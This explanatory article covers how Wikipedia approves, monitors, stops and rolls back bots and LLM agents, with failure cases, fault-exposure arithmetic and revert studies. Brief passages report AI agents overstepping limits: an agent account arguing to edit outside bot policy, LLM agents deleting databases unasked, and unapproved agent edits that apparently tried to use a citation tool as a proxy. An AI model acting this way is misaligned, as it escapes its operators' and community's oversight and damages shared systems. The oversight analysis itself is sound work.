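# Halting and rolling back malfunctioning automated agents in shared online systems

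## What are approved automated agents, and why must they be stoppable?

In a shared online system, many people and programs change the same data. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers edit the same articles, and every reader sees the result immediately. Other examples are stock exchanges, where many firms send orders to one market, and cloud platforms, where many teams run software on the same machines. Some of the changes come from automated agents, which are programs that make changes without a person deciding each one. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

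Wikipedia's automated agents, called bots, repair broken links, revert vandalism, archive old discussions and import statistics. R. Stuart Geiger, in a chapter of Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011), reported that 17 of the 20 most prolific editors of the English-language Wikipedia were bots and that bots made about 16% of all its edits. Each bot needs approval, which is the community's permission to do a stated task. LLM agents are a newer kind of agent in which a large language model chooses the steps.

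### Why bots face a stricter standard than people

Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, gives three reasons for holding bots to high standards before approval. They can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a person's, and they may cause severe disruption if they malfunction or if someone misuses them. In March 2026, *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), a news column in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, still described the policy as the standing rule for bots.

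The lack of scrutiny is partly deliberate. Volunteers find bad edits by reading a running list of recent changes, and a busy bot would fill that list with its own edits. So an approved bot's account has a bot flag, and the wiki software leaves flagged edits out of the list by default. The flag also lifts some of the technical limits on an ordinary account. Wikipedia therefore checks bots much more before they start running than afterwards.

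Under the policy, each bot runs from its own account, normally with "Bot" in the name, and edits only while logged in. This lets other editors find all of a malfunctioning bot's edits in one place, and lets an administrator stop the bot by blocking its account. Tools that suggest a change and leave the decision to a person count as assisted editing and usually need no approval. Assisted and automated editing are harder to tell apart at high speed. If a person makes rapid edits with errors that an attentive human would have avoided, the editing has to stop, whether or not a program was involved.

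A bot should also make no more than 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for more, and all but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. Reverting vandalism is urgent, unlike renaming categories.

### How a bot gets approval

The operator first files a public request describing exactly what the bot will do, whether it runs by itself, how often and at what rate. The request also links to any discussion in which other editors agreed that the task should be done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work proposed. Before approval, the operator may try the code only on test pages, with very few edits, or on their own user pages.

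Any editor may join the discussion that follows, which covers both technical questions and whether the task is a good idea. Wikipedia's bot policy encourages operators to notify the parts of the community that the bot will affect, because agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often led to controversy once others noticed.

A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of technically experienced volunteers approved by the community, then typically authorises a short trial. The bot edits real pages while its operator reviews the edits and fixes any mistakes. An editor on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page put the usual length at 50 or 100 edits (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008). If the trial reveals problems, the group can order a longer one.

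The group then approves or declines the task based on the trial and the discussion. It can skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially one from a trusted operator. After approval, a bureaucrat (a user who can assign such rights) gives the account its bot flag, and the operator may start the full run.

Approval covers a specific task and does not let the operator run the bot however they like. A completely new task usually needs a new request. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, because even a good driver gets into trouble without one and a licensed driver still has no right to speed. Bots with administrator rights can do more damage, so their operators must already be administrators and, where practical, the bot first does a dry run without those rights.

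### Why approval cannot rule out later faults

A trial covers only a small share of the edits a bot will make, so it can miss faults. In Wikipedia's approval request *Full date unlinking bot* (2009), an editor counted more than 650,000 articles with the kind of date link the bot was meant to handle. Suppose that such a bot mishandles one article in a thousand. A trial of 100 edits on randomly chosen articles would show no fault about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100), yet the full run would damage about 650 articles. Even if the bot mishandled one article in a hundred, the trial would show no fault more than a third of the time. Real trials may miss faults more often, because the trial pages may not resemble the unusual pages the bot edits later.

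Some tasks cannot be adequately tested this way. Wikipedia's bot policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from correcting spelling or grammar, because nobody can foresee every case in which an apparent error is correct. One exception is for operators who can show that no false positives will arise, for instance by working once through a complete, prepared list of changes. Another is for tasks such as vandalism reversion, where the community has knowingly accepted a certain rate of wrong reverts.

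After the trial, operators may also make small fixes and improvements without a new review, and any of these changes can introduce a serious bug.

Other faults are errors of judgement, which no test of the code would reveal. Geiger's chapter in Lovink and Tkacz follows HagermanBot, which added signatures to comments that people had left unsigned. Its operator filed the request on 1 December 2006. One member of the approvals group asked for a proof of concept, asked a technical question and approved the bot about 24 hours later, with no other editor taking part. The bot signed 790 comments on its first day and made slightly over 5,000 edits in the next five. The operator fixed its programming errors promptly, but there was a longer dispute over the bot even when it worked as designed, because some editors did not want a program signing their comments at all. The dispute ended only when the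 operator let people opt out. HagermanBot was slow by the speed norm, averaging well under one edit a minute, yet it made thousands of edits before the dispute was settled.

Trials are even less informative for LLM agents, since a model may choose different steps for the same task on another day. Libera.Chat is a chat network on which bots need permission to join a channel. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records a policy of assuming that a language model may spuriously take any action that the software around it permits. On that assumption, an agent's permissions matter much more than its good behaviour in a trial. The record also notes that staff had received several emails from people running such agents who seemed to think that the policy did not cover their software.

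The same idea had come up on Wikipedia that March. An account named TomWikiAssist, which ran on Anthropic's language model Claude, created an article and then posted arguments that an AI agent is more than a bot and should be allowed to edit outside the bot policy. Editors blocked the account. According to Bluerasberry and colleagues, this was the first block of a self-declared AI agent, though they thought a person had probably set the whole thing up. The account's user page, as quoted in The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, included a promise in the agent's name to take responsibility for the accuracy of its content, but the bot policy assigns that responsibility to the operator.

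### How many faulty edits a bot makes before it stops

Since faults will get through, the practical question is how far one runs. Exposure is the number of faulty changes that an agent makes before someone stops it. For a bot that works at a steady rate and gets every edit wrong,

exposure = edits per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop).

The minutes to notice run from the first faulty edit until a person recognises the problem. The minutes to stop run from then until the last edit, including any time spent looking for someone with the power to act.

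Take a bot at the customary ceiling of 20 edits a minute. If it takes 110 minutes for anyone to notice the fault and another 10 to stop the bot, the exposure is 20 × 120, or 2,400 faulty edits. At 10 seconds each, reverting them by hand takes 24,000 seconds, about 6.7 hours. Changing one number at a time shows where the savings are:

| Case | Edits per minute | Minutes to notice | Minutes to stop | Faulty edits | Hours to revert by hand |
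|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 110 | 10 | 2,400 | 6.7 |
| Lower rate | 5 | 110 | 10 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Earlier alarm | 20 | 20 | 10 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Faster stop | 20 | 110 | 5 | 2,300 | 6.4 |

Cutting the edit rate to a quarter prevents as much damage as raising the alarm an hour and a half sooner. Halving the time to stop hardly helps here, because most of the damage came before anyone noticed. The Guild Wars Wiki, which covers a video game, has a strict rule on stopping. Guild Wars Wiki's *Bots* requires that every user have a way to pause a bot within 5 edits. In the example, that rule would only reduce the total to 2,205, because the bot had already made 2,200 faulty edits before the alarm.

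The rate also determines whether a person can undo a bot's edits as fast as it makes them. An attentive volunteer who needs 10 seconds per revert can undo six edits a minute, just enough to keep up with a bot making 5 a minute. If the bot makes 20 a minute, the volunteer falls 14 further behind every minute.

In practice, a fault often affects only some of an agent's edits. If only 5% of the edits in the example are wrong, there are 120 bad edits instead of 2,400, but someone may have to look through all 2,400 to find them. A fault that shows up rarely will also probably take longer to notice.

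A complaint from August 2008 closely resembles the worked example. An editor wrote on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page that they had checked their watchlist (a list of recent changes to pages that an editor follows) in the morning and found that a malfunctioning bot had already made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. That is about eight a minute, less than half of today's customary ceiling. The editor proposed limiting new bots to perhaps 5 edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits, so that people would have a decent chance to intervene. The limit would have held the bot to 600 edits over the same two hours, but it would have expired after 3 hours and 20 minutes, well before the end of a night's sleep.

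The respondent said that trials of 50 or 100 edits already avoid the problem. This is true during the trial, and a quota protects better than a speed limit because the bot stops even if nobody is watching. But the quota gives no protection once the full run starts. Later that month, another editor suggested a permanent middle tier, with most approved tasks limited to 10 edits a minute and only a few bots with overwhelming support running as fast as the servers allowed. The same respondent thought this was unnecessary because, after the trial, the main reason to limit speed was server load, and automated tools could undo a faulty bot's edits very quickly. Such tools do shorten the 6.7 hours in the example, but they don't reduce the hours during which readers see the wrong text, and they work less well once other people have edited the same pages.

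The 2024 policy text contains no special limit for a bot's first 1,000 edits, perhaps partly because slow editing makes large jobs take so long. In the date-unlinking request on Wikipedia, an editor calculated that 6 to 7 edits a minute would cover 9,000 to 10,000 articles a day, so 650,000 articles would take more than two months of uninterrupted running. At 20 edits a minute the job would take about 23 days, and at 5 a minute about 90.

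Bots also keep running when few people are watching. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, as saying that an LLM agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", at a scale beyond any human editor. An operator can set a bot's rate in advance, but how long a fault goes unnoticed depends on who is watching.

### Stopping, reversing, fixing and withdrawing approval

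A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles might have a bug that makes it start removing live ones too. When people say that someone has "dealt with" a broken bot like this, they may mean any of four things.

Stopping the bot, either by blocking it or by using a switch its operator has provided, prevents further wrong edits but does not repair the articles it has already damaged. Reversing its changes, which Wikipedians call rollback when it covers a whole set of edits, restores the categories, but the bot may remove them again if it is still running. Unless the operator corrects the code, the bot will make the same errors when restarted, and correcting the code does not undo the earlier ones.

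Withdrawing a bot's approval removes only its permission to run. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, editors can ask for any approved task to be re-examined, which may end with the approval revoked, the bot flag removed or new conditions placed on the bot's work. None of these outcomes stops a running program, and an account without its flag can still edit, though its edits are more visible. A bot can also be blocked without losing its approval, and administrators have one standard notice for approved bots that have malfunctioned and another for bots that were never approved.

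Stopping the bot comes first because it can keep making faulty edits for as long as it runs. Once it has stopped, the operator and the community can take their time over the remaining work. Under the policy, the operator of a bot with administrator rights should shut it down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour, without waiting to find the cause.

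## How do approved agents go wrong?

Once a bot has stopped, its operator has to find the cause, because that determines what must change before the bot runs again. The operator can fix a bug by changing the code, but that won't resolve a dispute like the one over HagermanBot, where editors objected to the task itself.

### Faults in the code

A Wikipedia bot called Anybot created 4,092 articles about algae by copying information from the database AlgaeBase. Editors discussing the articles' deletion found that the bot had introduced serious errors into nearly every article, and in 2009 they deleted 4,077 of them. This was possibly the largest deletion from a single discussion, according to Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2009).

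Some of the errors concerned basic biology. In *WikiProject Algae*, Mono (2010) interviewed Kleopatra, a volunteer who edits articles on algae. She recalled that the bot's articles listed cyanobacteria, which are bacteria, as eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. A specialist would have seen the mistake on the first page, but a program with a wrong rule repeats the mistake on every page the rule applies to. This repetition can also make errors easy to correct by program, but someone tried to repair the algae articles with a bot and failed.

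In January 2019, a bug caused RonBot to add articles on American footballers to a list of players with no declared position, although most of the articles already gave one. Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* examined a random sample of 20 RonBot edits that people had undone and attributed 90% of them to a malfunction. Similar faults can occur in stock markets. In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders.

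### Rules that need human judgement

Other bots apply their rule correctly and still do harm, because the right edit depends on the surrounding text. Wikipedia's bot policy calls such edits context-sensitive changes. Its examples include correcting spelling, converting words from one regional variety of English to another, and replacing codes with characters that an editor may not recognise. A program that changes "colour" to "color" throughout an article on an American subject will also change the word in the title of a British book.

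Replacing codes with characters led to a long dispute. The Greek capital alpha looks just like a Latin A. Editors can type either the letter itself or an HTML entity, a code made up of an ampersand, the word "Alpha" and a semicolon, which a browser displays as the letter. In 2011 a bot called Yobot was replacing these codes with the letters. Readers saw no difference, but anyone who opened the page to edit it now saw what looked like an ordinary A.

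In *Bot policy/Archive 25* (2011), an archive of Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor objected to a change Yobot was making to Greek letters. The editor argued that the change does no harm in a passage written entirely in Greek, where every letter is obviously Greek, but that a single Greek letter in an English article is different. Yobot did not distinguish between the two cases. Its operator thought the question belonged to the Manual of Style, Wikipedia's guide to how articles should be written.

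Another editor saw the change as a matter of formatting, closer to what the policy calls a cosmetic change, which readers cannot see. The first editor answered that bots may make cosmetic changes in the same edit as a visible one, so this label would allow the Greek-letter changes. The second editor replied that bots obviously should not be doing this under any label, so the two disagreed only about which rule Yobot was breaking.

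It was also unclear who should decide the question. The complaint started on a noticeboard for bot owners. When the question went unanswered for a week on the policy talk page, the complainant took this as a refusal by the Bot Approvals Group to decide and moved it to the Manual of Style's talk page. Another editor then explained that the group applies the policy but has no special authority over it, and recommended going back to the bot owners' noticeboard. By 2024 the policy text matched the complainant's view, and it now classifies such replacements as context-sensitive wherever the character might be hard to identify while editing.

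Yobot's edits did what its operator intended, and the complaint was about that intention, so Yobot wasn't malfunctioning here. A bot malfunctions when its edits differ from what its operator meant it to do, and the operator will then usually agree that something is wrong and fix it. The edit alone may not show whether a bot has malfunctioned, so an editor who finds an unwanted A on a page has to know what the operator was trying to do.

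In March 2012 editors on the same talk page worked out a test for cosmetic changes. Before saving an edit, the bot would have the wiki software render the page with and without it, and would skip the edit if the two versions looked the same to readers. An editor promptly added the test as an option in AutoWikiBrowser (AWB), a program that some operators use to run their bots. If the test works as intended, it would stop Yobot's Greek letter changes when the bot changed nothing else, but it would still allow them alongside a visible change. The complainant had pointed out this gap the year before.

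In 2017 the wider argument over Yobot's cosmetic edits reached Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on disputes the community has failed to settle. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2017), the first of two cases that year established that if anyone stopped or blocked Yobot over a series of edits, its operator could not continue them from his own account with semi-automated tools where this might reasonably look like evading the block. The second case, *Magioladitis 2* (2017), added a general principle that editors must stop and discuss a series of similar edits when others raise concerns about them, however fast or slow the editing. The operator maintained that his edits were beneficial and that the conflict had not affected readers, but under this principle he still had to stop before arguing his case, as he would have for a bug.

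### Exceeding the approval, or outliving it

An approved bot can also do work that nobody approved. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) mentions a case on the German Wikipedia in which a developer expanded a bot's work beyond its approved task, causing a controversy that the community had to resolve. The English Wikipedia's bot policy allows both a block and sanctions against the operator in such a case.

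Operators can easily go beyond what was approved. AWB includes a package of common fixes that can be switched on all at once. Some change what readers see and others are cosmetic, and the Arbitration Committee held the operator responsible for keeping all of them within policy and the bot's approval. The editor who brought the second Yobot case also complained that the bot's operator had made fast, bot-like edits from his own account while a Yobot task was still waiting for approval. LLM agents can do more damage when they overstep, and some have deleted databases without being asked to.

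A task can also lose support after it is approved. In 2008 a bot called ClueBot II used NASA data to create thousands of tiny articles about asteroids. According to Wikipedia's history of its bots, editors have since deleted a large percentage of them, judging that the asteroids did not merit their own articles, and redirected the titles to a table. This kind of failure is hard to express as exposure, because the bot may have made no edit that anyone considered faulty at the time.

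Sometimes people disagree about whether an approved task ever had community support. The editor who brought the Yobot case said that its operator, as a member of the Bot Approvals Group, had approved purely cosmetic bot tasks without any consensus. The editor had asked the community to reconsider several approvals and said it had revoked every one. The operator answered that editors had taken AWB's general fixes for granted for six years. His account suggests that the community changed its mind about the fixes, while the other editor's suggests that the approval process failed at the start.

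### Bots that undo each other's work

Two bots can each follow their instructions and still work against each other. One of FrescoBot's jobs was to shorten links whose displayed words repeated the linked page's name. Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and it wrote its links in the longer form. Every month or two FrescoBot shortened the links, and Mathbot's next daily update lengthened them again. The conflict lasted from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, until someone reported it and a developer fixed it. Readers would not have noticed, since both forms display the same words.

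A bug can also cause two bots to revert each other repeatedly. Cyberbot II's job was to add archived copies to references with dead links, but in July 2016 it began deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the missing part, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. The article on the Central African Republic's foreign relations had 41 of these reverts in four days. Geiger and Halfaker counted 396 across the 15 affected pages. The bots' operators did not disagree with each other, and once editors reported the bug, Cyberbot II's operator quickly disabled the bot and fixed the bug.

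In another case, the bots had contradictory instructions. In August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new name but forgot to remove an old redirect that pointed the other way. RussBot followed the redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's operator was watching closely and removed the redirect. A clash between automated processes also set off the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, the cloud platform.

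Mathbot's lists caused a harder dispute. They linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a title. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links in articles, and other bots kept replacing them. Mathbot's developer wanted an exception because mathematics editors used the lists as a working index. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed that the lists in the encyclopedia would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematics editors. A bug fix could not have settled the dispute, because the bots on both sides were doing what their developers wanted.

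### How often do bots fight?

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) tried to measure this across Wikipedia. They collected every edit in 13 language editions from January 2001 to 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition, and identified 1,549 bots. They counted an edit as a revert if it restored an earlier version of an article exactly. To find reverts, they computed a hash for each version of an article, a short code based on the full text that is the same whenever the text is the same.

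Suppose a bot edits an article, a person then edits it, and a second bot restores the text from before both edits. The method records one revert, by the second bot against the first, because the first bot's edit came directly after the restored version. The researchers treated all of one operator's bots as a single bot and left out reverts between a bot and its own operator.

Bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times for people reverting other people, mostly because bots edit much more. The researchers' table shows about 2 reverts per 1,000 edits among bots and 79 among people.

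Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some pairs continued for years. People typically responded within two minutes, after a day or after a year. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other. On the English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted the other in 46% of the pairs of bots in the data, compared with 9% for pairs of people.

Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate may end up in continuous disagreement. They thought the likely cause was that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions, where naming rules may differ slightly. The researchers noted that disagreements made up a small proportion of what bots did, although the Guardian's *Study reveals bot-on-bot editing wars raging on Wikipedia's pages* (2017)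 described the site as a battleground of silent wars. The researchers also believed that the conflict had ended after 2013, when Wikidata, a shared database, took over the links between languages.

### Why maintenance can look like a fight

Geiger and Halfaker doubted that a revert between bots meant that the bots disagreed. Each had volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years, and both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. This experience helped them interpret the records, though it might also have inclined them to defend the community. They gathered 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions, covering 2001 to 2016. Of these reverts, 561,936 were in articles.

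One of their examples was the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In July 2008 an editor replaced the hyphen in the title with a longer dash, and the old title became a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new one. In February 2009 another editor added spaces around the dash, so the old title now led to a redirect that led to the article. Within five hours Xqbot pointed the old title straight at the article. Seven months later a third editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot pointed the old title at the unspaced version again.

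DarknessBot restored exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced, so any standard count includes its edit as a revert. But the two bots were running the same code for the same task, and each edit was correct when the bot made it. Any disagreement was between the people who kept renaming the article, and they may only have been following a style guide that had changed. DarknessBot made 24 other edits of this kind within a few minutes, one for each of the other redirects.

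Routine work can produce huge numbers of such reverts. In March 2013, Addbot began removing links between language editions because Wikidata now stored them. In about three weeks, it reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots. Its operator had approval from many language editions, and the work ended as planned without major objections. On a smaller scale, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires.

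To classify so many reverts, Geiger and Halfaker first examined individual cases, then searched for wording typical of each kind of revert in the edit summaries, the short explanations that bots leave with their edits. They developed more than 60 of these wording patterns and checked random samples of the matches. The results for articles on the English Wikipedia were as follows.

| Kind of revert between bots | Share |
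|---|---|
| Maintaining links between language editions | 49.4% |
| Correcting redirects that lead to other redirects | 45.2% |
| Other routine work | 2.6% |
| Identified fights | 1.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |
| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |

Across all seven editions, the last three rows totaled 3.5%, and the researchers concluded that real conflict made up no more than 4% of the reverts between bots in articles. To get a closer estimate, they kept only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots with more than one revert on the same page. After they removed the routine work, 3,007 reverts remained, about 0.5% of the total.

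The 0.5% is a rough figure. Only 1,732 of those reverts belonged to identified fights, and most of the others were unclassified. But the filter would miss a real clash that produced only one revert on a page. The method also relies on edit summaries, which describe what the operator programmed the bot to do. Cyberbot II's summaries described its edits as rescuing references while it was deleting them. Even if the true figure were several times higher, though, conflict would still be an uncommon reason for bots to revert each other.

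The two studies measured different things, so they seem to disagree about how often a bot reverts back. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair of bots across a whole language edition. Geiger and Halfaker looked at single pages and found that in 93.9% of cases the other bot did not revert back on the same page. Two bots that each fix thousands of redirects will probably revert each other somewhere in a language edition, even if they never revert back and forth on the same page.

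### What the revert counts leave out

Taha Yasseri, a co-author of *Even Good Bots Fight*, later reported that people revert up to 8% of bot edits in some language editions and that other bots revert about 2% (*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, 2025). These percentages are weak evidence about current bots because he does not say which data they come from, and the Wikipedia data he describes cover the site's first ten years. The 2% is also higher than the figure in Geiger and Halfaker's data, where 0.5% to 1% of bots' article edits reverted another bot.

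Yasseri adds that bots still in their trial phase are especially likely to have their edits reverted, so some of the 8% may come from trials working as they should. A revert by a person also doesn't show that the bot was wrong. Newcomb and Mangane found that when people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they were also reverting a person's edit 93% of the time. Typically, someone had added poor material, AnomieBOT had tidied its references, and a second person had then removed all of it.

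The two sides in the debate over bot fights agree on more than the press coverage suggested. Both found real conflicts, some lasting years, and both found that bots maintaining links between languages made a large share of the reverts. Geiger and Halfaker's later data also fit the other team's belief that Wikidata changed the situation. On the English Wikipedia, reverts between bots in articles peaked at 99,694 in 2013, partly because of clean-up work like Addbot's, and fell to 13,245 in 2016.

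Researchers still disagree about how well Wikipedia manages its bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues saw no formal means of coordination in the community. Geiger and Halfaker pointed to the approval process and to discussions between operators, and in every conflict they examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem. But the approval process did not prevent the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot, which nobody noticed for more than two years.

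A count of reverts cannot settle this, because it shows that a text returned to an earlier state but not why. One of the fights that Geiger and Halfaker identified was a bot cleaning up after another bot that an administrator had blocked for malfunctioning, so a repair can be counted as a conflict. Other failures leave no reverts. Anybot's articles would not appear in the count, because editors deleted them instead of restoring an earlier text. Disputes like the one over Yobot may also leave few reverts, since the guidance in the bot policy is to report unwanted cosmetic edits to the operator rather than revert them. The count also cannot distinguish good edits from faulty ones that nobody has noticed.

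## Who notices a malfunction, and how long does it take?

The bot in the earlier example should remove only deleted categories from articles, but it starts removing live ones. At three in the morning, it removes the article on a small Portuguese village from the category for villages in that district. The text still reads normally, and only a link at the bottom of the page is missing. Several people and tools might catch this edit, but any of them could easily miss it.

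### Who might see the edit

An edit filter could catch the malfunction first. Edit filters are rules, written by volunteers, that the wiki software applies to edits before saving them. Depending on the rule, the software may block the edit, warn the editor or only log the edit. Filters work well for damage that follows a known pattern, such as a new account blanking a page. But people and bots routinely remove categories for good reasons, so a useful rule for this fault would have to check whether each category still existed. Writing that rule in advance would require foreseeing the fault, and anyone who foresaw it could have put the same check in the bot.

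Volunteers could find the edit in the feed of recent changes, but the feed hides edits flagged as bot edits by default. Editors who follow the article may see the edit on their watchlists unless they hide bot edits there too. An article on a small village may have no active followers.

An editor who sees the edit will probably read its summary first. Wikipedia's bot policy requires informative summaries, but this one will describe removing a deleted category, much as Cyberbot II's summaries described rescuing references.

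The editor may also take the edit for an isolated mistake. If the bot damages a thousand articles, a thousand editors may each see one wrong edit on their watchlists. Someone who restores the category and moves on repairs one article while the bot keeps running. The pattern becomes obvious only when someone opens the bot's list of contributions, which shows all its edits together.

That person then has to tell someone who can act. The bot's user page must identify its operator, and the policy asks people to report minor problems on the operator's talk page or the bot's. Operators can have the wiki email them when a message arrives. They must be reachable on Wikipedia or a related wiki that accepts the same login, because outside sites may require a separate registration and email can reveal who is complaining. Editors can report urgent problems on the administrators' noticeboard, a public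 page for requests to administrators, and must notify the operator when they do.

Under the policy, people should also assume good faith and not panic. This is sensible for minor errors, but a bot editing at the usual maximum rate makes another 1,200 edits during every hour spent waiting for a reply.

### How the bot flag hides faults

The feed leaves out bot edits because a busy bot would otherwise fill it. Wikipedia's *Bots/Dictionary* calls this flooding and notes that the bot flag reduces it but never eliminates it. But the software cannot distinguish good bot edits from bad ones, so it hides both. Volunteers can choose to display bot edits, but those edits may then flood the feed.

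A bot normally gets its flag only after approval, so its trial edits are visible in the feed and on watchlists. Under the bot policy, unflagged bots should edit more slowly for this reason. When the full run starts, the bot makes many more edits and fewer people see each one. Volunteers may therefore notice an unapproved bot sooner than an approved one making the same mistakes. The same may be true of a person who makes rapid, repetitive edits from an ordinary account, since that account has no flag either.

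A flagged account can leave individual edits unmarked, so that they appear in the feed as usual. Bots that notify people about discussions do this. An operator could also do it for a sample of a bot's edits. If a bot making 20 edits a minute left one in 50 unmarked, it would add only 24 entries an hour to the feed. The bot policy does not require this, and volunteers looking for vandalism might still overlook a missing category.

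### Why a busy bot can look healthy

A bot's program also usually keeps a log that the operator can check for the pages it edited and any errors, such as an edit the wiki rejected or a crash. But the program treats the removal of a live category as a success, so the log will show nothing unusual. Many bots also start automatically at set times, including while the operator is asleep. The log may be most useful after someone has complained, when the operator needs a list of the affected pages.

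Another bot, SDZeroBot, maintains Wikipedia's Bot Activity Monitor, which checks whether bots have edited recently. Wikipedia's bot dictionary describes the monitor as mostly useful for telling operators about crashes. It could alert the category bot's operator if the bot crashed and stopped editing, but it wouldn't flag the bot for removing live categories.

A monitor could also raise an alarm when a bot edits much more than usual. This would probably catch a bot that suddenly treated every category as deleted, or one stuck in a loop, but not one that worked at its normal pace and got one edit in 20 wrong. Someone has to check the edits to find that fault.

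### How long faults have gone unnoticed

Accounts of bot failures rarely give both the time of the first faulty edit and the time someone noticed it. The editor who complained in August 2008 found the malfunctioning bot after about two hours. Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT reverted each other on one article for four days, and the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot lasted two and a half years before anyone reported it. LLM agents used DseWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board. They made their first successful edit on 24 May 2026 (tbreak, 2026) and more than 15,000 edits in about two months (Business Today, 2026).

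An average of these times would mean very little. The two hours come from one editor's recollection. The four days are how long two bots kept reverting each other on a single page, and the two months are how long the agents on DseWiki kept editing. In both of those cases, someone may have noticed before the activity stopped. The DseWiki agents also had no approval or bot flag, and far fewer people watch that site than watch Wikipedia. The list includes only cases that somebody thought worth writing about. If an operator notices and fixes a fault within minutes, there may be no complaint to find later, and a fault that nobody has noticed cannot appear in the list.

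The cases suggest that the kind of damage affects how quickly someone notices it. The 2008 bot's edits appeared on a watchlist that somebody read that morning. Mathbot and FrescoBot changed the form of links without changing how they looked to readers, so few people had reason to investigate. AnomieBOT's repairs may have delayed the discovery of Cyberbot II's malfunction, because someone opening the article after a repair would have found the reference intact.

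### Checking a sample of the edits

An operator can find faults before anyone complains by running a trial, then reviewing a random sample of edits during the full run.

The arithmetic is the same as for trials. If a fraction f of a bot's edits are faulty and the operator checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no faulty edit is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 2% of the edits are faulty, a sample of 50 contains no faulty edits about 36% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 5% of the time. The table adds a rarer fault and assumes that each check takes 10 seconds.

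| Edits checked | Chance of missing every fault if 2% are faulty | Chance if 0.5% are faulty | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 78% | 8 minutes |
| 150 | 5% | 47% | 25 minutes |
| 600 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 100 minutes |

As a rule of thumb, an operator who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one fault needs to check about 3/f edits, where f is the fraction of edits that are faulty. If one edit in a thousand is faulty, that is 3,000 edits, or more than eight hours of checking.

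The calculation assumes that the sample is random. If a bot works through articles alphabetically, its first 150 edits are not a random sample, and a fault that affects only articles about chemical compounds might not appear until much later. The operator also has to recognise a fault when they see one, which depends heavily on knowing the subject, as Anybot's errors in the algae articles showed. An operator who overlooks half the faulty edits they check will find none in a sample of 150 about 22% of the time, instead of 5%.

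Sampling is more useful when the bot works in batches. The bot might make 500 edits, pause, and continue only after its operator has checked 150 of them. A new bug can then affect at most 500 edits before the next check, even if the operator is away. The check may still miss a bug that affects few edits, but the operator gets another chance to catch it with each batch.

The drawback is the amount of work. At 20 edits a minute, a batch of 500 takes 25 minutes, and checking 150 edits takes another 25. The 650,000 articles in the date-unlinking request would need 1,300 batches and about 540 hours of checking, which a volunteer is unlikely to do. A more realistic approach would be to check heavily at the start, reduce the checking as the bot proves reliable, and increase it again whenever the code changes. The bot policy already has a similar rule for bots with administrator rights, whose operators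 must watch them closely during trials and after code updates.

### An alarm based on reverts

A program could also track the share of a bot's recent edits that other editors have undone, and alert the operator when that share rises above its normal level. This could reveal a malfunction even when many editors each correct an error without telling anyone.

Suppose editors normally revert 1% of a bot's edits, or 2 in every 200, and an alarm sounds when they have reverted at least 8 of the last 200, or 4%. If ordinary reverts occurred independently, about one in every thousand groups of 200 edits would contain 8 or more reverts by chance. A bot making 20 edits a minute around the clock completes 144 such groups a day, so it would set off about one false alarm a week. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults but cause more false alarms, and operators who get too many may stop responding.

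In practice, people who undo a bot's edit are often trying to remove someone else's, as with AnomieBOT, so a single vandal or an argument on a few busy pages could trigger an alarm based on reverts. The alarm would also miss damage that nobody has corrected, including most faults on pages that few people read. An operator would still need to check samples of the bot's edits to find those.

### Finding agents that nobody announced

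All these checks depend on people knowing which edits come from the bot and who runs it. In October 2026, the organisation that hosts Wikipedia reported on agents for which neither was clear.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) described edits, attempted intrusions and heavy traffic from agents that the foundation believed OpenAI operated. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes (practice pages), and none appeared on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation thought these were potentially malicious attempts to use the tool as a proxy to fetch data from other sites for the agents. Nobody had sought approval for any of the edits.

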